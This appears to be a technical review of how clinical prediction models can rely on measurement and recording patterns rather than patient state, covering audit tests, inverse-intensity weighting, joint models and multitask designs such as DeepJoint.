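The inputs of the first Epic model explicitly included clinicians' actions. In most models the recording pattern enters less visibly, for instance through filled-in missing values or the length of a record, and a good AUROC doesn't show whether the model uses it. A model relies on the recording pattern if its prediction changes when the pattern changes but the evidence about the patient's condition stays the same. This is hard to test exactly, because a record with different measurements usually contains different evidence too. The available tests are approximations, some much better than others.

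### A model of the pattern alone

The easiest test is to train a process-only model, which uses the recording pattern without the measured values, and check its score. *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs* (Hendel, 2026) reports this test for a 12-hour sepsis forecast in intensive care. A model given only the hour of the stay and counts of recent measurements reached an AUROC of 0.761 on new patients. Adding the raw clinical values raised it only to 0.779.

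Some of that 0.761 comes from the hour of the stay, which doesn't depend on what anyone chose to measure. Hendel found that the hour alone predicted sepsis better than the raw values did. A process-only model should therefore be compared with a model that uses only the hour.

As with the Boston laboratory tests, a high score from the recording pattern alone doesn't show that a particular model uses the pattern. The same problem arises in natural language inference, where a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. Classifiers that see only the hypothesis do better than chance, because its wording contains clues to the answer. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) took examples that such a classifier labelled correctly and edited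 the premise so that a different label became correct. Models trained on full examples could still use the premise to override the clues in the hypothesis.

A low score from a model given only part of the input also proves little. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) hides one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis, so that only the pair identifies the label. In the extreme version, a model given both can be perfect even though a model given only one can do no better than chance.

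A ward could produce the same effect. Suppose a protocol orders a repeat test after every high result and none after a normal one, and half of all results are high in both ill and healthy patients. Staff follow the protocol except when a patient is deteriorating, when they do the opposite. Half of the deteriorating patients then have a repeat, as do half of the others, so a process-only model has an AUROC of 0.5. A model that is also given the results can identify every departure from the protocol, and therefore every deteriorating patient.

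These scores mean little if the same patient appears in both the training and the test data. Using only counts of measurements from the last six hours, Hendel could judge whether two records came from the same patient with an AUROC of 0.879 (0.685 when the other patient was one of the most similar). A model could therefore recognise its training patients by how often staff measured them. When Hendel divided each patient's hours between training and test data, filling gaps with the last measured value seemed to raise the AUROC for sepsis by 0.163, compared with 0.046 when the test patients were new.

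### Hiding the mask

To test what the mask contributes, one can retrain the model without it or blank it in the finished model, and the results can differ greatly. Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026), in *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, ran both tests on age. Blanking age in their finished model reduced its AUROC for cardiovascular disease more than blanking any laboratory test did. Retraining without age changed the median AUROC across diagnoses by only 0.004, since other inputs could take its place. Blanking tests whether the finished model relies on an input, though the blank itself may disrupt the predictions, while retraining tests whether a new model needs that input.

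Neither version removes the pattern if the filled gaps still reveal it. In *Missingness as Signal*, Park and Hong (2026) predicted death from ten variables in MIMIC-IV, one of which, acidity (pH), was missing at 90% of the time steps. The standard preparation fills such gaps with a predefined value that a model could recognise. Park and Hong instead turned each variable into an image of its frequencies over time and blanked the regions without measurements, but they caution that filled values may still affect neighbouring regions. One can check this directly by training a classifier to recover the mask from the prepared input, which still contains the pattern if the classifier succeeds.

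### Shuffling the values

This test keeps the mask and times as they are but swaps each recorded value with another patient's value for the same quantity. If the trained model still predicts nearly as well, it must be relying on the recording pattern or on whatever else stayed the same, such as age.

A collapse in performance is harder to interpret. It shows that the model uses the values, but the model may also use the recording pattern, and shuffled values actively mislead it. *Coefficient of Variation Masking* (2025) describes a related experiment that added noise to past laboratory values without changing their timing. Models trained with the paper's proposed method were 2.1 times as sensitive to the noise as the comparison models, so they depended more on past values, but not necessarily less on timing.

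### Deleting and re-timing records

Deleting records from the test data changes the recording pattern and removes information about the patient, so either could explain a drop in accuracy. Keeping the number of records fixed and changing only which ones remain removes much of this ambiguity. *The Effect of Missingness-Pattern Mismatch on Method Selection for Time-Series Classification* (2026) gives a simple procedure that deletes k = ⌊rT⌋ points under every pattern, where T is the length of the series and r is the missing rate. The points are chosen without looking at values or labels, and every model gets the same deletions.

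Pike applied the idea to intensive-care records from eICU. Without retraining the models, he kept about a quarter of the measurements from each patient's first 48 hours, chosen either at random or to spread across the whole period. Spreading them out rather than choosing them at random reduced log loss by 0.007 for the model with values and trajectories, and by 0.043 for the model that also had features describing how often and when measurements were taken. Deleting the last 12 hours of measurements, rather than an equal number at random, raised log loss by 0.007 and 0.032 respectively.

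As on HAR-C, an equal number of records doesn't guarantee equal evidence. But both models had the same measurements, and the one without timing features barely benefited, so the other model most likely changed much more because it relied on timing. This result doesn't show how large the effect would be on complete records, because keeping a quarter of the measurements made every record unlike the training data.

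Retraining helps show whether the recording pattern has stopped being informative or the model is using it incorrectly. When Pike reduced the number of measurements, the timing features stopped helping, but they helped again after retraining on equally sparse records. The sparse pattern was therefore still informative, and the original model had used it incorrectly.

A comparison model is also useful when the number of records changes. *Existence Precedes Value* (2026) compares forecasting models trained with 10% of values missing and tested with 50% missing. A version that also learned to predict which values would be recorded did worse than one that used only the values. Both were missing the same values, so the missing values alone can't explain the difference. Because the gaps were random, the difference reflects sensitivity to an unfamiliar recording pattern, not a shortcut.

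Re-timing can also reveal timestamps that give a model information too early. In the data for *TWICE* (2026), a generative model of intensive-care patients, 10% of clinical notes had a service time before the note existed. Moving all notes to their filing times lowered the mean AUROC of a simpler comparison model from 0.8444 to 0.8434, about the same as the difference between two fits of the same model.

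### Cases where pattern and state conflict

The most direct evidence comes from patients whose recording pattern conflicts with their condition. The mask-following rate on HAR-C measures this with artificial patterns, and evaluating a sepsis model's predictions from before clinicians suspect sepsis is a looser test of the same kind. Hospital records contain natural conflicts in patients who deteriorated without extra tests and in patients who had many extra tests but stayed well. A model that ranks the second group as higher risk than the first is probably relying on how closely staff monitored them. However, staff tend to overlook patients who look well, so the vital signs may mislead any model. A comparison model without pattern features should therefore score the same patients to show whether it makes the same error.

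Editing a single record avoids that problem. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) uses this method on AI models that judge where another AI system's run went wrong. The researchers move one cue in the log and leave the error where it was, so any change in the answer comes from the cue. They also measure accuracy, because moving a cue can make a judge less accurate even if the judge doesn't follow it.

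A hospital could test this by taking the record of a patient with a normal potassium result at 8:00 and inserting an identical result at 12:00. A second normal result is, if anything, reassuring, so if the predicted risk rises, the model is responding to the fact that someone repeated the test. The model would then be relying on the recording pattern, even if clinicians do repeat the test when they are worried and the higher prediction is correct.

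### Probing the network

A probe is a small model trained to recover information, here the mask, from a network's internal outputs. If it succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it in its final prediction. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, even an untrained network passed this test to some extent, so any probe needs an untrained network for comparison.

One part of Kim and colleagues' PRISM model learned to reconstruct the mask, and a probe recovered the mask from that part's outputs with an AUROC of 0.97. When they left this part out and retrained the rest, average accuracy on HAR-C fell only from 80.6% to 80.0%. The remaining part may have learned some of the same information, but accuracy clearly depended on the mask far less than the probe's success would suggest. A stronger experiment would take a trained network, erase the information that the probe uses,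 and check whether the predictions change.

### Other hospitals and other years

Testing a model at a site where staff record data differently shows whether its reliance on the recording pattern does harm, but patients, treatments and diagnostic codes usually differ there as well. Comparing two versions of the model at the new site, one with recording-pattern features and one without, removes much of the effect of these other differences.

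Pike's models were developed at one Boston hospital, where pattern features slightly improved predictions for later patients. Across 204 other hospitals, the pattern features showed no clear benefit, raising the log loss by 0.0011 (95% confidence interval −0.0009 to 0.0036). The trajectories of the values still helped there, lowering the log loss by 0.0145.

In the opposite direction, models trained on many hospitals did benefit from pattern features when Pike applied them to the Boston patients, even after he cut the training set to the size of the Boston one. Adding more Boston patients to the original training set had not produced a clear benefit elsewhere. Both results fit Pike's suggestion that models need to see varied measurement practices. Good performance at one new site is therefore weak evidence that a model does not rely on the pattern, because the site may have similar measurement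 practices or the model may have learned a version of the pattern that holds in both places.

### Auditing a cancer model

Lübberstedt and colleagues trained their model, a transformer, on 2.8 million laboratory results from 3,905 patients with multiple myeloma or ovarian cancer at a Munich hospital. Given 10 to 30 days of results, it predicts which of 162 complications the hospital will newly record within the next two years. Their control analyses gave these mean AUROCs:

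| Model or test | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Counts of measurements and time span only | 0.649 |
| Full model | 0.734 |
| Full model, identities of the laboratory tests permuted | 0.57 |

The transformer receives one entry for each day with at least one measurement. Each entry has values for 39 laboratory tests. On average, the hospital had done 43% of them, and a separate model imputes the rest. The accompanying indicators then mark all 39 as present, so the transformer has no direct record of which tests a doctor ordered. But imputation doesn't add or remove days, and each entry includes its calendar position, so the input still differs between a fortnight with five measurement days and one with two.

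The researchers' conclusion that the transformer cannot recover which tests doctors ordered is probably a little too strong. Each filled value equals the imputation model's prediction from the other results, whereas real values differed from its predictions by 0.21 standard deviations on average. A powerful network might learn to detect this difference, and training a classifier to recover the mask from the filled entries could test that.

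### Why 0.149 is not a share of 0.234

The counts-only model is 0.149 above chance and the full model 0.234. Sicker patients have more tests and also worse results, so the recording pattern and the test results carry overlapping information. The ratio of the two margins, 64%, therefore doesn't measure how much of the full model's performance comes from the recording pattern.

Shi, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit bias in ICU electronic health record data*, predicted death within 12 hours in intensive care with an AUROC of 0.76 from measurement patterns alone, 0.85 from values and patient characteristics, and 0.86 from all of these together. Dividing each model's gain over chance (an AUROC of 0.5) by the full model's gain would attribute 72% of the performance to the patterns and 97% to the values and patient characteristics. These shares overlap, since the patterns raise the AUROC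 by 0.26 over chance on their own but by only 0.01 when added to the other data.

AUROCs wouldn't add up even without overlap. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, then

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where d is the difference between the group averages in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.649 corresponds to d ≈ 0.54. Two independent scores of this quality combine to d ≈ 0.77, which gives an AUROC of 0.71 and not 0.80.

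The 0.149 may not reflect only the recording pattern. According to the paper's methods, models restricted to one family of summaries also received age and sex, which probably applies to the counts-only model. If that model counted each laboratory test separately, it also received information that imputation hides from the transformer.

The drop to 0.57 shows that the transformer needs the right values in the right places. Lübberstedt and colleagues correctly point out that permuting the tests leaves the overall amount of testing unchanged, so the performance of a model that relied on monitoring alone would not have collapsed. But the transformer could still use the number and spacing of days alongside the values. Suppose it adds a pattern score with an AUROC of 0.649 to a value score that varies twice as much between patients. If permutation turns the value score into noise, the standardized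 difference d shrinks from 0.54 to 0.54/√(1 + 2²) ≈ 0.24 and the AUROC becomes 0.57, so a model that made full use of the counts could produce the published result.

### The washout

Tests shortly before a diagnosis may belong to the investigation that led to it. To see how much this mattered, Lübberstedt and colleagues left a gap after the last laboratory result and excluded cases diagnosed during that gap. Relabelling these cases as negative instead would have put patients with the complication among those without it.

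With a gap of 90 days, the AUROC for death stayed at 0.70, while the AUROC for bacterial infections fell by 0.062. Prediction remained above chance for all eight groups of complications at every gap up to 180 days, so the model was not just detecting the final investigation. However, longer gaps leave fewer cases, and at 180 days only 41% to 51% of the positive cases remained for several groups. Some complications also recur, and 42% of the kidney-disease cases excluded at 90 days had another qualifying event later. The loss of accuracy therefore partly reflects which cases remained.

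A washout can't rule out reliance on long-lasting patterns, because a patient whom doctors have watched closely for a year still has many measurement days three months before a diagnosis. Applying the same washout to the counts-only model would show how much of its 0.649 remains.

Testing a model on data from another hospital doesn't show whether it relies on the recording pattern either. The AUROC for fungal infections fell from 0.75 in Munich to 0.56 in MIMIC-IV, while kidney disease fell only from 0.74 to 0.69. The researchers found that these losses tracked differences in diagnostic coding, which they couldn't separate from differences between the patients. The audit shows that the transformer uses laboratory values, but not how much it relies on the measurement days. Changing the spacing of those days in the trained model's input, while keeping their number and the results fixed, would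 test this more directly.

### A protocol for model builders

1. Keep each patient entirely in either the training or the test data, and give each record the time at which it became available.
2. Train a clock-only model and a process-only model, and try to recover the mask from the prepared input. These steps show what there is to exploit.
3. Train a comparison model on the same values without explicit pattern features, and refit both models several times to see how much their results vary by chance.
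4. Shuffle the values in the finished model's test records and keep the mask.
5. Re-time or replace records with their number fixed, and run both models on the same altered records.
6. Score the natural conflict cases with both models, and insert repeated normal results into individual records.
7. Test both models at a site or in a period with different recording rules.

A model relies on the recording pattern if the finished model still predicts well in step 4, beyond what the clock, age and sex explain. It also relies on the pattern if changing the pattern in step 5 or 6 shifts its predictions clearly more than the comparison model's, and more than refitting does. In the conflict cases, the shift should be towards the outcome that the pattern suggests. The reliance is a shortcut if it also makes predictions worse in step 6 or 7.

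The builder should decide before testing how large a shift would matter. If the tests find no shift but could have missed one that large, the verdict should be "unresolved". *Did the Grid Erase the Event?* (2026), a proposal for auditing medical data pipelines, prescribes this verdict when a statistical test merely fails to find a difference.

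## How do statisticians correct for records that cluster when things are bad?

In 2007, researchers reported that blood glucose in critically ill patients rises and falls over the day, and attributed this to the body's internal clock. Kervezee, Dashti and colleagues (2024), in *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, describe a reply in the same journal that attributed the rhythm at least partly to staff measuring sicker patients more often. The daily pattern became much weaker with time-weighted averages, which weight each reading by the time it covers.

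An invented example shows how such a rhythm can arise. Ten patients have constant glucose, eight of them at 7 mmol/l and two sicker ones at 12. Staff test all ten on the early-morning round and only the two sicker ones at 14:00. The average reading rises from 8 to 12, although nobody's glucose has changed.

Knowing that a test took place at 14:00 can help a model predict who is ill. But the glucose researchers wanted to know how glucose behaves at every hour, including the hours without a reading. The recording pattern biases that kind of estimate, as well as estimates of what a treatment does. Few researchers correct for this bias. A review cited in *Mixed‐effects models for health care longitudinal data with an informative visiting process* found that 86% of studies using routinely collected data reported too little to judge whether visits were informative, and only one used a method that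 could deal with the problem.

### Inverse-intensity weighting

Suppose a patient spends one day in intensive care, where a blood value is 10 and nurses measure it four times, and one day on a ward, where the value is 5 and they measure it once. The plain average of the five readings is 9, but the true average over the two days is 7.5. Weighting each reading by one over the rate of measurement (1/4 in intensive care and 1 on the ward) corrects this:

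(4 × ¼ × 10 + 1 × 1 × 5) / (4 × ¼ + 1 × 1) = 15 / 2 = 7.5

The general argument uses the intensity λ(t), the rate of recording at time t. If Y(t) is the value at time t and the readings take place at times t₁, t₂ and so on, the expected sum of the recorded values is

E[Σ Y(tⱼ)] = E[∫ Y(t) λ(t) dt]

so closely watched periods count too much. Dividing each value by its intensity cancels λ:

E[Σ Y(tⱼ)/λ(tⱼ)] = E[∫ Y(t) dt]

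The right-hand side no longer depends on when anyone took a reading. Dividing by the length of the period gives the average over all times. The same step works with a model's squared error at time t in place of Y(t), so it can also correct a model's training.

Lin, Scharfstein and Rosenheck developed this approach in 2004 for studies in which follow-up depends on the outcome, and it goes back to work by Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao from 1995. Because the true intensity is unknown, analysts estimate it, often with a model of the time between visits:

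r(s) = r₀(s) exp(zη)

Here s is the time since the last visit, r₀ is a baseline rate, z contains whatever in the record might predict the next visit, and η is a set of coefficients. Each reading gets the weight exp(−zη).

The way the weights are centred can undo part of the correction. *Mixed‐effects models for health care longitudinal data with an informative visiting process* describes centring them on 1 by subtracting their mean and adding 1. In the two-day example, this would change the weights from 0.25 and 1 to 0.85 and 1.6, giving a weighted average of 8.4 instead of the correct 7.5. Dividing the weights by their mean also centres them on 1, but it preserves their ratio, so the average stays at 7.5.

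### When the weights fail

The method works only if the recording rate is always above zero and the analyst can predict it from the record. If the ward never measured the value when it was five, the record would contain only tens, and no weighting could recover the missing value. A rate close to zero is also a problem. A reading taken once every 20 days would get a weight of 20, so one unusual result could dominate the average.

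The requirement of a predictable rate means that sampling must be at random, in the sense that recording depends only on what the record contains. Suppose the ward value isn't always 5 but is 7 on bad days and 3 on equally common good days. A nurse can tell from the patient's appearance which kind of day it is, but doesn't write it down, and takes on average 1.5 readings on a bad day and 0.5 on a good one. The analyst sees an average of one reading per ward day and gives all of them a weight of 1. The average ward reading is

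(1.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 3) / 2 = 6

and the estimate for the whole stay is (10 + 6) / 2 = 8 instead of 7.5. Weighting has still helped, since the plain average would be 9.2. If the nurse had recorded the impression every day, the analyst could have used weights of 1/1.5 and 1/0.5 and obtained 7.5.

In an intermediate case, a patient comes to the clinic because of new symptoms, and the doctor records them during the visit. Vanderschueren and colleagues show that correction is still possible in principle, since the symptoms are on record whenever there is a reading. But estimating the visit rate requires knowing how often such symptoms occur on days without a visit, when nobody records them. Their method avoids this difficulty by assuming that visits depend only on earlier entries. This assumption suits appointments a doctor schedules better than visits by patients who come because they feel worse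 that day.

### Joint models

Joint models use a different approach and estimate the visits and the outcome together. Gasparini, Abrams and colleagues, who wrote *Mixed‐effects models for health care longitudinal data with an informative visiting process*, use two equations. For person i, the rate of the next visit and the value recorded at visit j are

rᵢ(s) = r₀(s) exp(wᵢβ + uᵢ)

yᵢⱼ = zᵢⱼα + γuᵢ + vᵢ + εᵢⱼ

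where w and z contain known characteristics such as treatment, and ε is noise. The random effects u and v are numbers that differ between people and that nobody observes directly. Someone who visits more often than their characteristics predict probably has a high u. If γ is positive, the model infers that this person's values are also likely to be high. If γ is zero, visits contain no such information. The model averages over all possible values of u and v instead of estimating them for each person, and it estimates γ from the data.

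Unlike the weights, this model allows something unrecorded to influence both the visits and the outcome. But it assumes that u and v are normally distributed, and that u explains all of the connection between visits and outcome that the known characteristics don't. In this version u also stays the same throughout follow-up, so it can represent chronic illness but not a nurse's worry on a particular day. DeepJoint, by Jeanselme and colleagues, uses neural networks to model recording and outcome together.

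### Five methods on simulated patients

To compare methods, Gasparini and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets of 200 people for each of several scenarios. Half of the people, chosen at random, had a treatment that raised the outcome by 1 and multiplied the visit rate by about 2.7. When visits and outcomes were unconnected (γ = 0), all five methods estimated the treatment effect with little or no bias. With γ = 1.5, the results differed:

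| Method | Estimated treatment effect |
|---|---|
| Joint model | Almost unbiased |
| Mixed model that ignores the visit times | Too low |
| Mixed model with the number of visits so far | Too low |
| Mixed model with the total number of visits | Much too low |
| Inverse-intensity weighting | Slightly too high |

A mixed model gives each person their own baseline, so it doesn't treat thirty readings from one patient as if they came from thirty patients. The comparison favored the joint model, because the data were generated from its own equations, and put inverse-intensity weighting at a disadvantage, because the unrecorded variable u influenced the visits. Inverse-intensity weighting also estimated the average outcome of untreated people poorly, and this error grew as visits became more frequent.

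Using the total number of visits as a feature may improve predictions of the outcome, but adjusting for it can reverse the sign of the estimated treatment effect. Treatment increases visits, so a treated person with the same visit rate as an untreated person must have a lower u, by 1 on the model's scale. With γ = 1.5, this lowers the outcome by 1.5, so comparing people with equal visit rates would make a treatment that raises the outcome by 1 appear to lower it by 0.5.

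Gasparini and colleagues added a scheduled yearly visit to a scenario with few other visits and a very strong connection (γ = 3). The mixed model that ignored visit times then recovered all the coefficients without bias. The joint model did too, although its estimate of γ was badly wrong. A clinic may therefore gain more from scheduling a few measurements than from using a sophisticated correction.

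Gasparini and colleagues also applied the five methods to 239,468 kidney-function readings from 36,527 people in England. Four methods gave similar curves. The fifth, the weighted method, gave an average about two units lower and a difference between men and women about seven times as large. The researchers see this as consistent with that method's bias in their simulations.

The weights probably had very little effect. The model for visits included only sex, and women's visit rate was 0.96 times men's, so the weights differed by only about 4%. The weighted analysis was therefore close to an ordinary regression in which every reading counts equally. The joint model found that people who came more often had worse kidney function, which would make such a regression's average too low. The lower estimate is therefore what one would expect with almost no correction, and it is weak evidence of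 how well-chosen weights would perform.

### Checks before choosing a model

If visits depend only on the recorded history, a correctly specified mixed model fitted by maximum likelihood needs no weights. Garrett, Feldman and Pullenayegum (2024), in *Bias in mixed models when analysing longitudinal data subject to irregular observation*, examined how much bias results when this condition fails. In a clinic, the chance of a visit depends on when the last one took place, because a doctor tells the patient when to come back. Earlier work had mostly assumed that it doesn't depend on this.

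Their joint model therefore uses the interval the doctor recommended instead of the one that elapsed. Recommended intervals are less erratic, and modern record systems store them. The model also allows a patient's temporary deterioration to coincide with a temporarily shorter recommendation, which a constant u cannot represent. It assumes that patients who come earlier or later than recommended do so for reasons unrelated to their health, such as a family holiday. A patient who comes early because of a flare-up violates that assumption.

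In the hardest of the simulations, 200 patients had a disease score that started at 7 on average and fell by 0.1 a year. They made about five visits each over two years, and doctors recommended shorter intervals between visits for sicker patients. The mixed model that ignored the visit process had an error of 0.03 in the yearly change, and the joint model had an error of less than 0.01. A regression that counted every reading equally was off by 0.75, enough to make it look as if patients were getting worse. Inverse-intensity weighting reduced this error to about 0.04, but its estimates varied more than four times as much between datasets as the mixed model's. In two other scenarios, the mixed model's bias was 3% and 6% of the true effect.

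Garrett and colleagues conclude that the mixed model is often good enough, but that analysts should look for four warning signs before relying on it. They applied three of the checks to a Toronto clinic for juvenile dermatomyositis, a rare autoimmune disease, with 149 patients and 2,912 visits:

| Warning sign | Check | Toronto clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Few visits per patient | Count them | Median of 18, which is reassuring |
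| Large lasting differences between patients | Divide the variance of the patient effects by the residual variance | About 0.65, a warning |
| Visits and outcomes go together | Model the recommended intervals and plot their patient effects against those for the outcome | Strong correlation, a warning |
| A known characteristic affects both | Test whether it predicts the intervals | – |

If a database lacks recommended intervals, the analyst can model the observed ones for the third check. The proposal gives no thresholds, so analysts must judge how large a warning has to be to matter. At the Toronto clinic, the mixed model and the joint model produced almost the same disease curve despite two warnings, perhaps because patients had so many visits. The checks are therefore more useful for deciding when to fit a joint model than for showing that the mixed model is wrong.

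### Weighting a neural network's errors

TESAR-CDE, the method of Vanderschueren and colleagues, applies inverse-intensity weights to a neural network that forecasts how a patient will do under a given treatment plan. The network is a neural controlled differential equation, which means that its hidden state changes continuously over time and can take in readings at irregular moments. An encoder summarises the record up to the present, and a decoder continues the hidden state into the future under the planned treatment. From this state the network predicts both the outcome ŷ and the recording intensity λ̂. For the outcome, training minimises

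Σ (y − ŷ)² / λ̂

over the recorded outcomes, so errors at rarely recorded times count more. A separate loss trains the intensity prediction on whether a reading took place. The network treats λ̂ as fixed when it learns to predict the outcome, because it could otherwise reduce its loss simply by predicting a high intensity everywhere.

One version trains two separate networks, first for the intensity and then for the outcome. The other, the multitask version, uses a single network whose hidden state is trained only on the outcome loss. Its weights therefore tend not to reflect influences on recording that are unrelated to the outcome. Correcting for those influences would make the estimates noisier without reducing bias.

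Vanderschueren and colleagues tested both versions on simulated lung-cancer patients, with 200 patients for training and 120 days of follow-up. Patients got one of two treatment schedules at random, so treatment choice could not cause bias. The daily probability of a tumour measurement was

λ = 1 / (1 + exp(−g(D/13 − ½)))

where D is the average tumour diameter in centimetres over the last 15 days and g controls how informative the recording is. With g = 0, every patient has a 50% chance of a measurement each day. With g = 6, a 10 cm tumour has an 83% chance and a 2 cm tumour an 11% chance, so a reading from the smaller tumour gets about 7.5 times the weight. The test data contained the tumour size on every day and under both treatments, so the test measured errors at all times and not only at recorded ones.

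The same kind of network without weights got worse as recording became more informative, and the multitask version had the lowest error overall. The two-network version usually beat the unweighted network, but did worse when recording was extremely informative and when readings became scarce, because a few readings then had very large weights. In another experiment, recording depended on ten characteristics unrelated to the tumour. Weighting did not help there and may have made the multitask version slightly worse. Irregular recording therefore justifies weighting only if something influences both the recording and the outcome.

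The weights can undercorrect longer forecasts because they depend only on what the record contains when the forecast is made. Suppose two patients have identical records today and therefore get the same weight. Tomorrow a reading shows that one has got worse, so staff measure that patient again on day five. Outcomes recorded on day five then come disproportionately from patients who got worse, and the weights don't account for this. The effect was probably small in the simulation, where forecasts covered at most five days and the intensity followed a 15-day average. It could be larger on a ward where one alarming result triggers a series of tests.

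### Does a flexible model need weights?

A model may not need these corrections if its inputs include whatever drives the recording. In the two-day example, a model with the patient's location as an input will predict 10 in intensive care and 5 on the ward, however many readings come from each place. Averaging its predictions over the two days gives 7.5 without any weighting.

*Extending Path-Dependent NJ-ODEs to Noisy Observations and a Dependent Observation Framework* (Andersson, Heiss and colleagues, 2024) makes a much more general claim of this kind about a neural model that learns to predict each new reading from everything recorded before it. Earlier work had proved that the model's forecasts converge to the best possible ones if observation times are independent of the quantity being forecast. The 2024 paper extends this guarantee to observation times that are only conditionally independent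 of that quantity, without changing the algorithm.

This doesn't contradict the tumour results, because the guarantee concerns what happens as the network and the training data grow without limit. A network trained on 200 patients can't fit all the data equally well, and without weights it will fit large tumours best because they supply most of the readings. The original guarantee also measures error just before each observation, so it is weaker for periods when observations are rare. Weighting probably matters most for small datasets and simple models, where extreme weights also do the most damage.

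Neither paper's assumptions allow for the nurse's unwritten impression. Vanderschueren and colleagues leave such unrecorded causes to future work, and their experiments use only simulated patients. A more demanding test could delete readings from the records of continuously monitored patients, using a rule that depends partly on a variable hidden from the model. Comparing the model's estimates with the complete records would then show how much error remains after weighting.

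## Should a learned model discard the recording pattern, use it, or be trained to withstand changes in it?

In prediction, the recording pattern is both useful information and a source of bias, so model builders have to decide how to handle it. They can keep it out of the model because measurement habits change, or use it as an input because it improves predictions while those habits last. They can also let the model use the pattern but prepare it for changes, either by making it predict the recording process as well or by training it on many different patterns.

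### Leaving the pattern out

If a model predicts only from the measured values, a new testing policy shouldn't change how it uses them. *Rethinking GNNs and Missing Features* (2026) suggests that models that include the mask will be less robust to such changes than models that assume values are missing at random, provided that this assumption holds both in training and in use. The paper proposes checking this by training models on data where half the values are missing for reasons that depend on the data, then testing them on data with random gaps or none. Such a change might happen when automatic collection replaces manual recording.

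Predicting from the values alone is difficult. *Prediction with Missing Data* gives the example of predicting severe brain injury from whether a patient takes anticoagulants, but patients with a brain injury often can't say whether they do. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 100 patients report taking the drug and 10 of them have a brain injury. Another 50 patients can't answer, and 30 of those have one. From the records, we can calculate a risk of 10% for patients who take the drug and can say so, and 60% for patients who can't answer.

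The records alone can't establish the risk for everyone who takes the drug, including those who can't say so. If 10 of the 50 silent patients take it and 8 of those are injured, the risk is 18/110 ≈ 16%. If 30 take it and 20 of those are injured, the risk is 30/130 ≈ 23%. Both cases produce the same records, so no amount of data can distinguish them without a further assumption.

In the same paper's simulations of five kinds of missing data, methods that used the pattern of missing values always came close to the lowest error possible with it. Multiple imputation and a related method, which aim to predict from the values alone, reached the lowest error possible without the pattern in three cases. In the other two, they reached neither benchmark. The training and test data always had the same kind of gaps, so the simulations don't test which methods still work when recording habits change.

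Deleting the mask may not remove the pattern either. The paper cites a proof that, as the training data grow, a flexible enough model trained on data whose gaps hold fixed values makes predictions that approach those of a model that receives the pattern as an input. This holds for almost any way of filling the gaps. A hospital that drops the mask could therefore still be using the pattern without knowing it.

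### DeepJoint

Jeanselme and colleagues take the view that a model should learn the recording process explicitly. Their model, DeepJoint, predicts the survival of intensive-care patients from the laboratory tests of their first 24 hours. A recurrent network reads the results, the mask and the time gaps, and summarises them in a vector h. Three smaller networks then use h to make separate predictions:

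- how soon the next tests will take place
- which of 21 tests they will include
- how high the patient's risk of death is

For the timing, the probability that the next tests take place within a time ε is

P(next tests within ε) = 1 − exp(−I(h, ε))

where I is a network whose output can only rise as ε grows. For survival, the rate of death at time t is λ₀(t)·exp(S(h)), where λ₀ is a baseline shared by all patients and S is another network. Training minimises

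(1 − α)·(survival loss) + α·(weighted timing and test losses)

with α set to 0.1 or 0.3. Afterwards, the researchers freeze the shared network and train the survival network a little further.

The theoretical argument for this design comes from earlier work on deliberately altered inputs. A network that performs several tasks should react less to small changes in its input. In the simple case where every pair of tasks has the same correlation r, the expected change in loss is proportional to

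√((1 + (M − 1)r) / M)

where M is the number of tasks and r measures how similarly their losses respond to a change in the record. With three unrelated tasks the factor is 0.58, so the model would be 42% less sensitive than with one task. With r = 0.5 it is 0.82, and with r = 1 the extra tasks don't help at all. Staff test patients because they look ill, so predicting tests and predicting death are probably related tasks.

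The theorem also assumes that the change in the record is infinitesimally small, and Jeanselme and colleagues concede that differences between medical settings are unlikely to be that small. The extra tasks could even make the model more sensitive to such changes, because they force h to retain information about when staff order tests, and nothing in the loss stops the survival network from relying on it. Only an experiment can show which effect is stronger.

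### Weekdays and weekends

The experiment used 31,692 patients from MIMIC-III, 6,827 of whom arrived between Friday and Sunday at 8 pm. Weekday patients averaged 3.3 glucose tests and 3.2 pH tests in their first day, compared with 2.5 and 2.3 for weekend patients. Jeanselme and colleagues trained each model once on weekday patients and once on weekend patients, using training sets of the same size, and tested both versions on the same patients.

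The table gives the C-index, the survival-model counterpart of AUROC. It is the probability that the model correctly ranks two patients by how soon they die. The first column of figures comes from a random split of all patients.

| Model | Random split | Weekend patients, trained on weekends | Weekend patients, trained on weekdays | Weekday patients, trained on weekdays | Weekday patients, trained on weekends |
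|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepJoint | 0.739 | 0.703 | 0.703 | 0.724 | 0.726 |
| Results, mask and time gaps | 0.744 | 0.693 | 0.697 | 0.721 | 0.708 |
| GRU-D | 0.735 | 0.692 | 0.672 | 0.715 | 0.719 |
| Last results and test counts | 0.748 | 0.703 | 0.687 | 0.732 | 0.722 |
| Last results only | 0.720 | 0.681 | 0.666 | 0.715 | 0.706 |
| Sequence of results only | 0.727 | 0.687 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 0.700 |
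| Results resampled every hour | 0.721 | 0.680 | 0.669 | 0.709 | 0.711 |

Using the recording pattern helped on the random split. Adding the number of tests to the last results raised the C-index from 0.720 to 0.748, the best score of all. DeepJoint's extra tasks did not improve on a network with the same inputs on that split.

### Does ignoring the recording process harm transfer?

Jeanselme and colleagues go further and conclude that ignoring the recording process makes a model transfer worse, a result they call counterintuitive. They measure "transfer loss", the absolute difference in C-index between a transferred model and one trained in the target setting. On weekend patients, the loss was 0.011 for DeepJoint and 0.015 to 0.016 for the three models without pattern features.

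These figures are very noisy. DeepJoint scored 0.703 on weekend patients whichever data it was trained on, so its average loss was zero, yet its reported transfer loss is 0.011. The researchers calculated the absolute difference in each of 100 random resamples of the test patients and then averaged the results, so chance differences in either direction count as loss. The signed differences in the table are more informative.

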